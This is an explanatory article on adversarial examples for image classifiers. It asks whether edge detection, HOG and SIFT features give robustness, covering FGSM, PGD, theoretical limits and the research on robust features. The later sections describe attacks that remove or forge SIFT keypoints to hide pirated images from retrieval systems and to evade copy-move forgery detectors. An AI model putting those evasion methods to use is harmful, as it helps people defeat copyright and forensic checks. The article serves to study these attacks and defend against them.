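# Do SIFT and edge detection protect image classifiers from adversarial examples?

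## What are adversarial examples, and what do edge detectors, HOG and SIFT compute?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures how to turn pixel values into labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The changed picture usually looks the same as the original to a person.

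One family of proposed defences gives the classifier hand-crafted features in place of the raw pixels, or beside them, in the hope that a change too small to see will hardly affect these features. Before neural networks learned features from data, engineers designed fixed rules for computing them from an image. The features describe, for example, where the image's outlines run or which way the brightness changes in each region. Edge maps are the simplest kind, and the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) and the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) are richer.

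### Attacks, budgets and accuracies

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet recognised correctly and shifted every pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. Most image studies apply it to each pixel separately, so on a scale from 0 to 1, no value may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 on the 0 to 255 scale may end up between 92 and 108. Budgets vary by dataset. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, allowed 25/255 on Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour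 photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (a large collection of detailed photographs). The budget is a rough stand-in for whether the changed picture looks the same to a person.

To find a harmful change inside the budget, an attacker usually follows a gradient. Training a network requires a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, holds one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the direction in which the loss rises as that value changes, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the direction and takes one full step:

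x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the method uses the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel's intensity, then shifts all the pixels at once. That paper's formula has a minus sign because its attacker picks a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label.

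Such small shifts can change a classifier's output a lot because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, which grows with the size of the image even though ε stays fixed. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attacker can move the score by about 47. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.12. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In their test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an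 error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

One large step can overshoot when the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and, after each one, moves any pixel that has left the budget back inside it:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for that correction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how reliable the search is in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For each of five images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the standard test. Their experiments used ordinary networks, whose gradients are informative, but some of the feature extractors below contain steps with no usable gradient.

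"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives a common statement of the defender's goal. The attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that makes the loss largest, and the defender looks for parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss small on average. Adversarial training pursues this goal directly. At each training step, the defender attacks the current network and trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels.

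In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters and any preprocessing. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Some black-box attackers query the model repeatedly to estimate in which direction to change the input. Others use a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use those against the real target. This can succeed because different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples in the same way.

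Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every change the attacker's budget allows. Nobody can try every change, so experimenters report accuracy under a particular attack, and the true robust accuracy can only be the same or lower. A high reported figure may reflect a strong classifier or a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 46% of test images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

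### Edge detection: Sobel and Canny

In image processing, "gradient" has a second meaning. The image gradient measures how brightness changes from one place in the picture to the next, and computing it requires no classifier, label or loss. Edge maps, HOG and SIFT all start from this gradient or something close to it.

The Sobel operator estimates the image gradient with a small convolution. It slides a 3 by 3 grid of weights across the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. The grid for horizontal change has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). A second grid, turned by 90 degrees, measures vertical change. If the two results at a pixel are Gx and Gy, the gradient's strength is √(Gx² + Gy²), and the ratio of Gy to Gx gives its direction. Where brightness jumps from 0.2 on the left to 0.8 on the right, Gx is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and where brightness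 is uniform, Gx is zero.

A map of Sobel strengths shows outlines as thick, fuzzy bands of varying intensity. Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, set out criteria for something cleaner. A detector should find the real edges, place them accurately and respond only once to each. The algorithm that carries Canny's name runs in five stages:

1. A Gaussian filter blurs the image slightly, which removes fine noise.
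2. The Sobel operator computes the strength and direction of the image gradient at each pixel.
3. Non-maximum suppression thins the bands. The algorithm compares each pixel with its two neighbours along the gradient direction, that is, across the edge, and sets it to zero unless it is the strongest of the three.
4. Two thresholds sort the remaining pixels. Those above the upper threshold are strong, those between the thresholds are weak, and the rest are not edges.
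5. Edge tracking, or hysteresis, keeps every strong pixel, and keeps a weak pixel only if it connects to a strong one.

The output is an edge map that labels each pixel as edge or non-edge. The user chooses the amount of blur and the two thresholds. Sun and colleagues found that more blur and higher thresholds made the edge map harder to disturb but removed detail that the classifier needed.

### HOG

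HOG keeps more information than an edge map about the direction of brightness changes, but less about their exact position. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) introduced it for finding people in photographs. The method computes the image gradient at every pixel, then divides the picture into small square cells. For each cell, it builds a histogram of directions, in which every pixel adds the strength of its gradient to the bin for the gradient's direction. A cell on the side of a lamp post has nearly all its weight in one bin, while a cell of grass has its weight spread over many.

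Lighting affects these totals, since a dim picture has weaker gradients everywhere. HOG therefore groups neighbouring cells into overlapping blocks and rescales the histograms in each block by their combined size. One cell can appear in several blocks, with a different scaling each time. In the original paper's experiments, fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and good block normalisation all contributed to the results.

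In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) used HOG to reduce each image from 4,096 values to 1,176. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels, converted them to grey and divided them into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Each of the 64 cells has a histogram with six direction bins, for a total of 384 numbers. Grouping the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 gives 49 blocks of 24 numbers each, or 1,176 in all.

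### SIFT

Edge maps and HOG cover the whole picture evenly, while SIFT selects points, called keypoints, and describes the area around each one. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) presents SIFT as a method for matching images. It is meant to find the same points in, for example, two photographs of a building taken from different distances and angles. A 500 by 500 pixel picture typically yields about 2,000 keypoints.

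To find keypoints, SIFT makes a series of increasingly blurred copies of the image and subtracts each copy from the next. A blob of a given size stands out most in the difference image at the matching level of blur. SIFT compares every pixel in the difference images with 26 neighbours, eight around it in the same image and nine in each of the two adjacent images. A pixel becomes a candidate keypoint if its value is larger than all of them or smaller than all of them. Its location in the image gives the keypoint's position, and the level of blur gives its size.

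This scan alone is sensitive to noise (Rey-Otero and Delbracio, 2014, *Anatomy of the SIFT Method*), so SIFT then refines and filters the candidates. It fits a smooth curve to the neighbouring values to locate each extremum more precisely than the pixel grid allows. It discards candidates with low contrast and those on a straight edge, because their position along the edge is poorly determined. In one of Lowe's examples, an image of 233 by 189 pixels, the contrast test reduced 832 candidates to 729, and the edge test reduced those to 536.

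SIFT then assigns each surviving keypoint an orientation. It collects the image gradients around the point in a histogram with 36 bins, one for every 10 degrees, and takes the highest peak as the orientation. If another peak reaches 80% of that height, SIFT creates a second keypoint at the same place with that peak's orientation. All later measurements are relative to the keypoint's orientation, so the reference frame rotates with the photograph.

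In its last step, SIFT computes the descriptor. It samples the image gradients on a 16 by 16 grid around the keypoint, at the blur level that matches the keypoint's size, and divides the grid into a 4 by 4 array of regions. For each region it builds a histogram of gradient directions with eight bins, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Samples near the centre count for more, and a sample close to the border between two bins contributes to both, so a small shift changes the descriptor only gradually. SIFT then scales the 128 numbers to unit length, caps each at 0.2 and rescales them. Adding a constant brightness to the picture does not change the gradients, and scaling to unit length cancels a change of contrast. The cap limits the effect of uneven lighting, which distorts the strength of gradients more than their direction.

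### Ordinary noise and a change chosen by an opponent

Lowe designed SIFT to cope with changes of scale and rotation, moderate changes of lighting and viewpoint, and ordinary image noise. When he added random noise of up to ±10% to every pixel, 95% of the keypoints that the detector found again at the right place and scale still had the right orientation, to within 15 degrees. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, that noise changes each pixel by up to 0.1, about three times the common adversarial limit of 8/255.

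We can infer little about attacks from this comparison, because random noise isn't chosen to cause errors. Its effects on any fixed weighted sum of pixels average out to zero, whereas an attacker chooses the pattern whose effects all push the sum in the same direction. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size had similar error rates, 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. A network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

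SIFT also has weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. Lowe notes that extrema close together are "quite unstable to small perturbations of the image", and that most matching errors under noise come from the first stage, the detection of position and scale. Random noise only occasionally changes which of these extrema SIFT detects, but someone who knows the algorithm can look for them and alter the image to change the result deliberately.

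### Replacing the pixels, or adding to them

Defences that use hand-crafted features come in two designs. Here, g is the preprocessor, the fixed step that computes the features, and f is the classifier that follows.

The first design replaces the pixels, and the whole system computes f(g(x)). In EdgeNetRob, by Sun and colleagues, g is an edge detector and f is a network trained only on edge maps. Because these maps leave out colour and texture, Sun and colleagues expected to lose some clean accuracy. Their second system, EdgeGANRob, uses an image generator to add plausible colours and textures back to the edge map before classification. This still counts as replacement, because the generator derives everything it adds from the edges and the classifier receives none of the original pixels.

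The second design gives the classifier both the pixels, x, and the computed features, g(x). *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) adds an edge map to a colour image as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue, and recomputes it from each input image. It combines this with adversarial training, so any gain could come from either or both. *SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) links each SIFT keypoint to its five nearest neighbours and passes the resulting graph through a network that summarises it in 128 numbers. A standard image network summarises the pixels in another 128, and a final classifier uses both sets. Keeping the pixels preserves colour and texture that would be lost if the features replaced them, but it also lets an attacker influence the classifier directly through the pixels.

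The case for both designs starts from the observation that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while convolutional networks, which build up their answer from many small learned filters, rely more on texture. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues with pictures that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw a cat, but the network answered "elephant". *ShapePuri* (2026) makes the same argument for a newer defence, and describes local texture and fine detail as the parts of an image most open to adversarial manipulation. If that is right, a classifier that has to rely on shape should be harder to fool.

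The next step in the argument is that small perturbations barely change the edges. Sun and colleagues reason that an attacker with a limited budget per pixel will find it very hard to make a particular edge pixel appear or disappear. The absolute values of the Sobel weights add up to 8, so a budget of 8/255 can change Gx by at most about 0.25. The strong edge in the earlier example, with Gx = 2.4, would easily survive that change, but a faint edge close to a Canny threshold might not. In Borji's example, the Canny edge map of a panda photograph stayed almost intact after four different attacks, as long as the perturbations were small. However, those attacks targeted ResNet152, a network that takes pixels as input, and were not designed to change edges.

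HOG discards fine detail by sorting gradient directions into a few wide bins and pooling them over whole cells. Hsain and colleagues tested whether this might also filter out an adversarial pattern.

For SIFT, He and colleagues state formally that, for any change within the budget, the distance between the old and new descriptors is much smaller than the distance between the old and new images, provided the keypoint stays close to where it was. That proviso assumes keypoint detection is reliable, but Lowe identified detection as the weak stage. They illustrate stability with keypoints under Gaussian noise, which is random rather than adversarial. The inequality is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Two SIFT descriptors of unit length can never be more than about 1.4 apart, because none of their entries is negative, whereas a change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has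 a length of about 12. The inequality would therefore hold even if the attack had replaced the descriptor with a completely different one.

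## Can a fixed preprocessing step remove adversarial vulnerability in principle?

A fixed preprocessor cannot raise the highest robust accuracy attainable on a set of images. Whatever g computes, the whole system h(x) = f(g(x)) takes an image and returns a label, so it is itself an image classifier. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write its robust accuracy as a probability, where x is an image and y its correct label:

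R(h) = Pr[ h(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x ]

Let R* be the highest value of R(h) among all rules for labelling images. Since f(g(x)) is one of those rules, its robust accuracy is at most R*. This limit depends on the images, their labels and the budget, and g changes none of these. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives lower bounds on the error of any classifier under attack, including one with an edge detector in front.

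R* falls below 100% when an attacker can turn two differently labelled images into the same image. Suppose a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. An attacker can turn either of them into the image halfway between. The classifier has to give that image a single label, which is wrong for one of the two. Preprocessing doesn't help, because g(x) is the same whichever digit the attacker started from. It can even create collisions between images whose pixels differ by more than 2ε. For example, a ripe and an unripe tomato with the same outline may have the same edge map even without an attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao search for such collisions between changed images in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*. Collisions between different classes limit how robust any classifier trained on the extractor's output can be.

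A preprocessor can still make a robust classifier easier to learn, and current networks have room to improve. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, calculated the lowest loss any classifier could reach under attack and found that robust training methods don't reach it at larger perturbation budgets. Part of the difficulty is a shortage of training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that labelled nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. A well-chosen g could supply some of what the network would otherwise need many more images to learn.

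### Adding features to the pixels

Adding features while keeping the pixels enlarges the set of possible classifiers without removing any, because the network can ignore the new inputs. The vulnerable classifier that ordinary training found before is therefore still available, and training will move away from it only if something favors a different one.

A linear model shows what that reason would have to be. Let the score be a weighted sum of pixels and features, with weights w on the pixels and v on the features:

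s(x) = wᵀx + vᵀg(x) + b

The Jacobian J is a table that records how much each feature changes when each pixel changes. If an attacker adds a small change δ to the image, the features change by about Jδ, or by exactly that amount if they are linear, like Sobel responses. The score then changes by

wᵀδ + vᵀJδ = (w + Jᵀv)ᵀδ

Each pixel thus has a total weight, made up of its direct effect on the score and its effect through the features. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its total weight's sign, and the score changes by

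ε · ‖w + Jᵀv‖₁

where ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. For a linear classifier on pixels alone, Schmidt and colleagues derive the same expression without the feature term. The classifier withstands every attack on an image exactly when its score favours the correct label by more than this amount.

Suppose a model gives three pixels the weights w = (2, 1, −1), whose L1 norm is 4, and we add a feature equal to the third pixel minus the first. If the feature's weight v is 1, the total weights become (1, 1, 0) and the norm falls to 2. If v is −1, they become (3, 1, −2) and the norm rises to 6. Ordinary training fits w and v to unchanged images without penalising this norm, so it may end up with either combination. Adversarial training takes the norm into account because it computes the loss after the attacker has moved the score. A linear feature offers nothing new in principle,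 since a model with pixels alone could have used the weights (1, 1, 0).

Edge maps and SIFT descriptors are not linear, so J varies between images and is undefined at some points. The first argument still applies, because a network can ignore a non-linear feature as easily as a linear one.

A designer can avoid this problem by using the feature to reject labels that conflict with it. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, ran a colour extractor beside a traffic-sign network and accepted the network's label only if it matched the sign's main colour. They used PGD to make the network classify stop signs as blue or yellow signs, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The extractor still output red for 93.5% of the successful attacks with a blue target and 95.3% of those with a yellow target.

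Those attacks targeted only the network. When Eykholt and colleagues tested perturbations at the limits of the budget around each stop sign, the extractor's output stayed the same for about 75% of the images. Most failures were on dark or poor-quality images. The veto can reveal an error but doesn't supply the right label, and it does nothing against an attack that makes the network label one red sign as another.

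### Replacing the pixels with features

If the features replace the pixels, the classifier can no longer rely on its old weights. The system is robust if g gives the same output for every image within the budget, because f then receives the same input and returns the same label. Eykholt and colleagues prove this for any f. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the idea to preprocessors that add random noise, as randomised smoothing does.

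A small perturbation to the image will usually change the output of the preprocessor g a little. If that output moves by at most η, and the classifier f's score changes by at most K per unit of movement, the score changes by at most Kη. A small η therefore helps only if K is not too large, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The features must also separate the classes. If g turned every picture into the same grey square, its output would be perfectly stable, but f could not tell the classes apart.

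The Sobel operator shows how these two requirements conflict. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the response Gx by up to about 0.25. A vertical step of contrast c, where brightness jumps by c from one column to the next, gives a response of 4c. If a simple detector marks an edge wherever the absolute response exceeds 0.2, the attacker can raise the response in a flat area from zero to about 0.25 and create an edge pixel. A step of contrast 0.5 has a response of 2.0, which the attacker can only reduce to about 1.75, so the attacker cannot erase this edge.

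A higher threshold protects flat areas but removes faint edges. The table shows which contrasts the attacker controls at three thresholds, still with ε = 8/255.

| Threshold on the response | Never an edge | Attacker can decide | Always an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | contrast 0 to 0.11 | above 0.11 |
| 0.3 | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.14 | above 0.14 |
| 1.0 | below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.31 | above 0.31 |

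Once the threshold is above 0.25, raising it further moves the contested band without narrowing it. This helps if few of the picture's edges fall in the new band and the classifier doesn't need the fainter ones. Robust Canny, a detector by Sun and colleagues, makes this tradeoff with an additional threshold on gradient strength.

These figures treat each position separately, but each pixel affects the responses at several positions, so the attacker cannot choose the responses independently. For example, the response cannot be +0.25 everywhere, because the added brightness would have to keep rising across the picture. But this constraint does little to protect a detector that ignores the sign of the response. Vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately darker and brighter by ε, give a response of +0.25 or −0.25 at every position in a flat area. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector would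 mark the whole area as edges.

A more sophisticated detector has the same basic problem. An attacker can darken one half of a flat area by ε and brighten the other half by ε, which creates a step of contrast 2ε, or about 0.06. The result has the same pixel values as a photograph that already contained such a step, so any detector that finds natural edges this faint will also find the artificial one, however much it blurs the image or thins the edges.

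### Why rounding works on handwritten digits

Simple preprocessing does give considerable robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. Eykholt and colleagues found that about 82% of the pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1. Binarisation rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, usually at a threshold of 0.5. On a picture that is exactly black and white, this undoes any change smaller than 0.5 per pixel, so g maps every image within that budget to the same output without losing anything from the original picture.

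Schmidt and colleagues analysed an idealised version of this case, in which each pixel is either −1 or +1 and tends to match a template for its class. In their model, to withstand attacks with a budget comparable to the strength of that tendency, a linear classifier needs a number of training examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. If a preprocessing step first rounds each pixel to −1 or +1, one example is enough to keep the error under attack to at most 1%, for any budget below 1.

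Experiments on the real digits are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues attacked a normally trained network at ε = 0.3, using a smooth approximation of the rounding step to give the attack a usable gradient. Accuracy under attack was 0% without rounding, 75.4% with rounding, and 80.9% with rounding after they retrained the network on rounded images.

They also produced a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. For each test image, they listed every rounded image that an attacker could produce and checked whether the network labelled all of them correctly. This certified 96.4% of the test images at ε = 0.1. The network seems to have been the adversarially trained one, since its clean accuracy matches that model's, so rounding may not explain the whole result. At ε = 0.3, the lists became too long for almost all images and the method certified only 4.3%, so the evidence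 at that budget comes mainly from attacks.

None of this breaks the limit R*. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the original network could have learned the thresholds itself, and that adversarially trained networks on MNIST do learn such filters. Building in the thresholds reduced the number of training examples needed. In tests by Eykholt and colleagues, binarisation also cut the time adversarial training took to reach 90% accuracy under attack from 273 minutes to about 19.

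Photographs do not have the gap between black and white that makes rounding safe. Their pixels take values throughout the range, and many lie close to any threshold that a designer might choose. Using more levels preserves detail but brings the thresholds closer together, so that a smaller change can push a pixel across one. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and a budget of only 2/255:

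| Levels per colour channel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 28.1% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 46.4% |

Choosing the levels to suit the data still left the classifier vulnerable. With 300 colours picked from the training images, accuracy was 94.4% on clean images and 20.5% under attack. With an adversarially trained base network and an attack budget of 8/255, rounding to evenly spaced levels raised accuracy under attack from 45.5% to 47.2% at best. Schmidt and colleagues also tried thresholds on CIFAR-10 and saw no significant difference.

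To explain the contrast, Chen and colleagues counted how many different rounded images an attacker could produce. In the median MNIST image, only about 47 of the 784 pixels could flip, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible outputs. The median CIFAR-10 image, rounded to 300 colours, had about 300²⁷⁶, and an ordinary network is likely to mislabel at least some of them. They argue that the same reasoning applies to preprocessing that works on small patches of pixels. Sobel filters work this way, so an edge map can be as stable as a binarised digit only if the image has similarly few gradients near the threshold. A clean line drawing might meet that condition, but fur or grass contains gradients of many strengths.

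Even on MNIST, this stability can cause errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits altered enough that a person reads them differently. Rounding makes them identical to the originals, so the classifier still assigns the old label with high confidence. At perturbation budgets near 0.5, a classifier should no longer ignore every permitted change.

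### Robust and non-robust features

Judging by the digits, stability seems to depend on both the data and the rule that computes the feature. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) formalize this in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*. They call a function of the image (ε, δ, γ)-robust if a change of size ε can move its value by δ or more for at most a fraction γ of images. To exclude constant functions, they also require the value to vary across the dataset.

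Their method builds such features from the distances between images. It forms a graph by connecting every pair of images within some distance T, then gives each image a number so that connected images have similar numbers but the numbers still vary overall. These numbers come from the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the connections. Suppose the images form two clusters, with distances of at most 4ε inside each cluster and at least 10ε between them, and let T be 6ε. If an attacker moves every image by up to ε, any distance changes by at most 2ε, so images in the same cluster stay within 6ε of each other and images in different clusters at least 8ε apart. The graph's connections therefore cannot change, and a feature that identifies the cluster is perfectly robust.

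Garg and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If any robust function exists on a dataset, their method finds one that is robust to a sixth of the budget, with a loss of stability that depends on the graph. In principle, this could show that no feature, hand-crafted or learned, would work on a given collection of photographs, but a useful bound would often require an extremely large dataset, and they describe the result as mainly theoretical. They tested their features on MNIST only with transfer attacks, because gradients required too much computation, and warn that stronger attacks might do better.

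A dataset can contain robust features without an ordinary network relying on them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain adversarial examples in this way. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature φ is useful if it correlates with the label:

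E[ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the attacker has chosen the worst change for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For a linear feature with pixel weights a, the attacker lowers the correlation by exactly ε‖a‖₁, the same quantity as in the linear model above. If the correlation is 0.8 and ε is 8/255, the feature is robustly useful only if ‖a‖₁ is below about 25.5. The definition applies whether a person or a network designed the feature. Ordinary training rewards any correlation with the label, so it does not distinguish robustly useful features from non-robust ones.

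Ilyas and colleagues supported this account with two experiments. In the first, they tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way, then gave the altered image the training image's label. A new network trained normally on the altered images was substantially robust. When they used a normally trained network to alter the images instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. This supports the idea of filtering the input, but the filter came from adversarial training, not a hand-written rule.

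The second experiment changed each image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, and used that class as the label. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images and help to classify them. A preprocessor that removes such patterns will therefore tend to reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat.

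Later work has qualified this account. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint robust cues in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in an experiment of the second kind. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats them as a separate category. Even if preprocessing removed every non-robust pattern from the data, the classifier could still have such quirks.

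*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) challenges both experiments. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, pictures with only non-robust features gave 64.5% of the normal accuracy in supervised training but only 7.4% in contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture without using labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also used AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, against networks trained on the supposedly robust pictures and found limited robustness. Their evidence suggests that cleaning the input is not enough if the classifier's training stays the same.

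A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. An attacker can then change many features slightly to produce a large change in one. In the small models Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this to the work of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that adversarial training drops non-robust features and so leaves fewer to represent. On synthetic data with known features, the dropped ones were exactly the non-robust ones.

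A preprocessor might reduce adversarial vulnerability by removing non-robust features before they reach the network. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that in trained networks, many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones that people can interpret. If so, it will be hard for a fixed rule such as an edge detector to remove the non-robust features without also removing robust ones.

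## Can edge maps, HOG and SIFT features themselves be attacked?

Attackers can alter edge maps, HOG features and SIFT features. Attacks on SIFT began in 2009, about four years before researchers described adversarial examples in deep networks. The early targets were content-based image retrieval (CBIR) systems, which search a large collection for pictures that match a query. Copyright holders use them to find pirated copies, so a pirate has a reason to alter a picture until the system misses it. *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems* points out that designers had tested these systems on severe distortions but not against opponents who study the algorithm.

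### Removing SIFT keypoints

In *Secure and Robust SIFT*, Hsu, Lu and Pei (2009) attacked the detection of keypoints. SIFT marks a keypoint where a difference image has an extreme value. The attack adds a small patch of brightness changes to the picture so that this value no longer differs from the runner-up nearby, and the keypoint disappears. They measured the distortion needed to remove between 10% and 90% of the keypoints in three standard test pictures. As a defence, they proposed transforming each image with a secret key before looking for keypoints, so that an attacker without the key cannot locate them.

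Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, repeated the attack on a retrieval system that held 100,000 photographs from Flickr. They attacked 1,000 of the photographs at seven strengths and used the altered versions as queries, and the system found the original every time.

To find out why, they counted the keypoints that the attack created and those it deleted. The photographs had an average of 1,034 keypoints before the attack.

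| Average per photograph | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoints deleted | 149 | 871 |
| Keypoints created | 109 | 605 |
| Image quality (PSNR) | 50.8 dB | 32.4 dB |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely the altered picture matches the original, and higher values mean less distortion. Changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30 dB. The keypoint attacks don't limit how much each pixel can change. They leave most of the picture alone but may change the pixels around a keypoint by much more than 8/255.

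The new keypoints lay close to the old ones and at the same scale. A descriptor summarises a whole neighbourhood, so a keypoint that moves slightly keeps nearly the same descriptor and still matches. In most cases, the attack had moved keypoints rather than removing them. Hsu and colleagues had not counted the new keypoints, so they overstated the attack's effectiveness. Some later attacks have the same problem. A comparison in the *Joint Austrian Computer Vision and Robotics Workshop 2020* found that replacing patches of the picture also created new keypoints with descriptors close to those of the deleted ones.

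Later in 2010, the same group did hide pictures from a system with 100,000 images. Their attacks, described in *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, removed keypoints and forged new ones at the same time.

Their removal method exploits SIFT's contrast test, which discards weak candidates. Each value in a difference image is a weighted sum of pixels, D = Σ G·I, where I stands for the pixel values and G for the filter's weights. Adding a patch p to the picture changes D by Σ G·p. The patch that lowers D by an amount δ with the smallest total squared change is

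p = −δ · G / Σ G²

This patch has the same shape as the filter, so it makes its largest changes where they affect D most. The patch by Hsu and colleagues is proportional to 1/G, so its largest changes are where the filter's weights are nearly zero. Do and colleagues found that this caused strong visible distortion. To forge a keypoint, the attacker reverses the sign to push a weak candidate above the contrast threshold.

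The same sum shows what an attacker could do within the budgets common in studies of classifiers. With Lowe's usual settings, the absolute values of the filter's weights add up to about a third, so a budget of 8/255 per pixel can change D by about 0.01. Lowe's contrast threshold is 0.03, so an attacker who targets one keypoint at a time could delete those with a response below about 0.04 and push candidates with a response above about 0.02 over the threshold. This attack would not remove stronger keypoints, but an attacker might still remove them by closing the gap between their response and a neighbour's.

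### Hiding copied regions in forged pictures

Forensic investigators use SIFT to detect copy-move forgery, in which someone copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture, for example to cover a person with sand. The copied region and its source have nearly identical descriptors. One widely attacked detector reports a forgery if at least four pairs of matching keypoints link two regions. A forger can defeat it by breaking enough matches to leave fewer than four.

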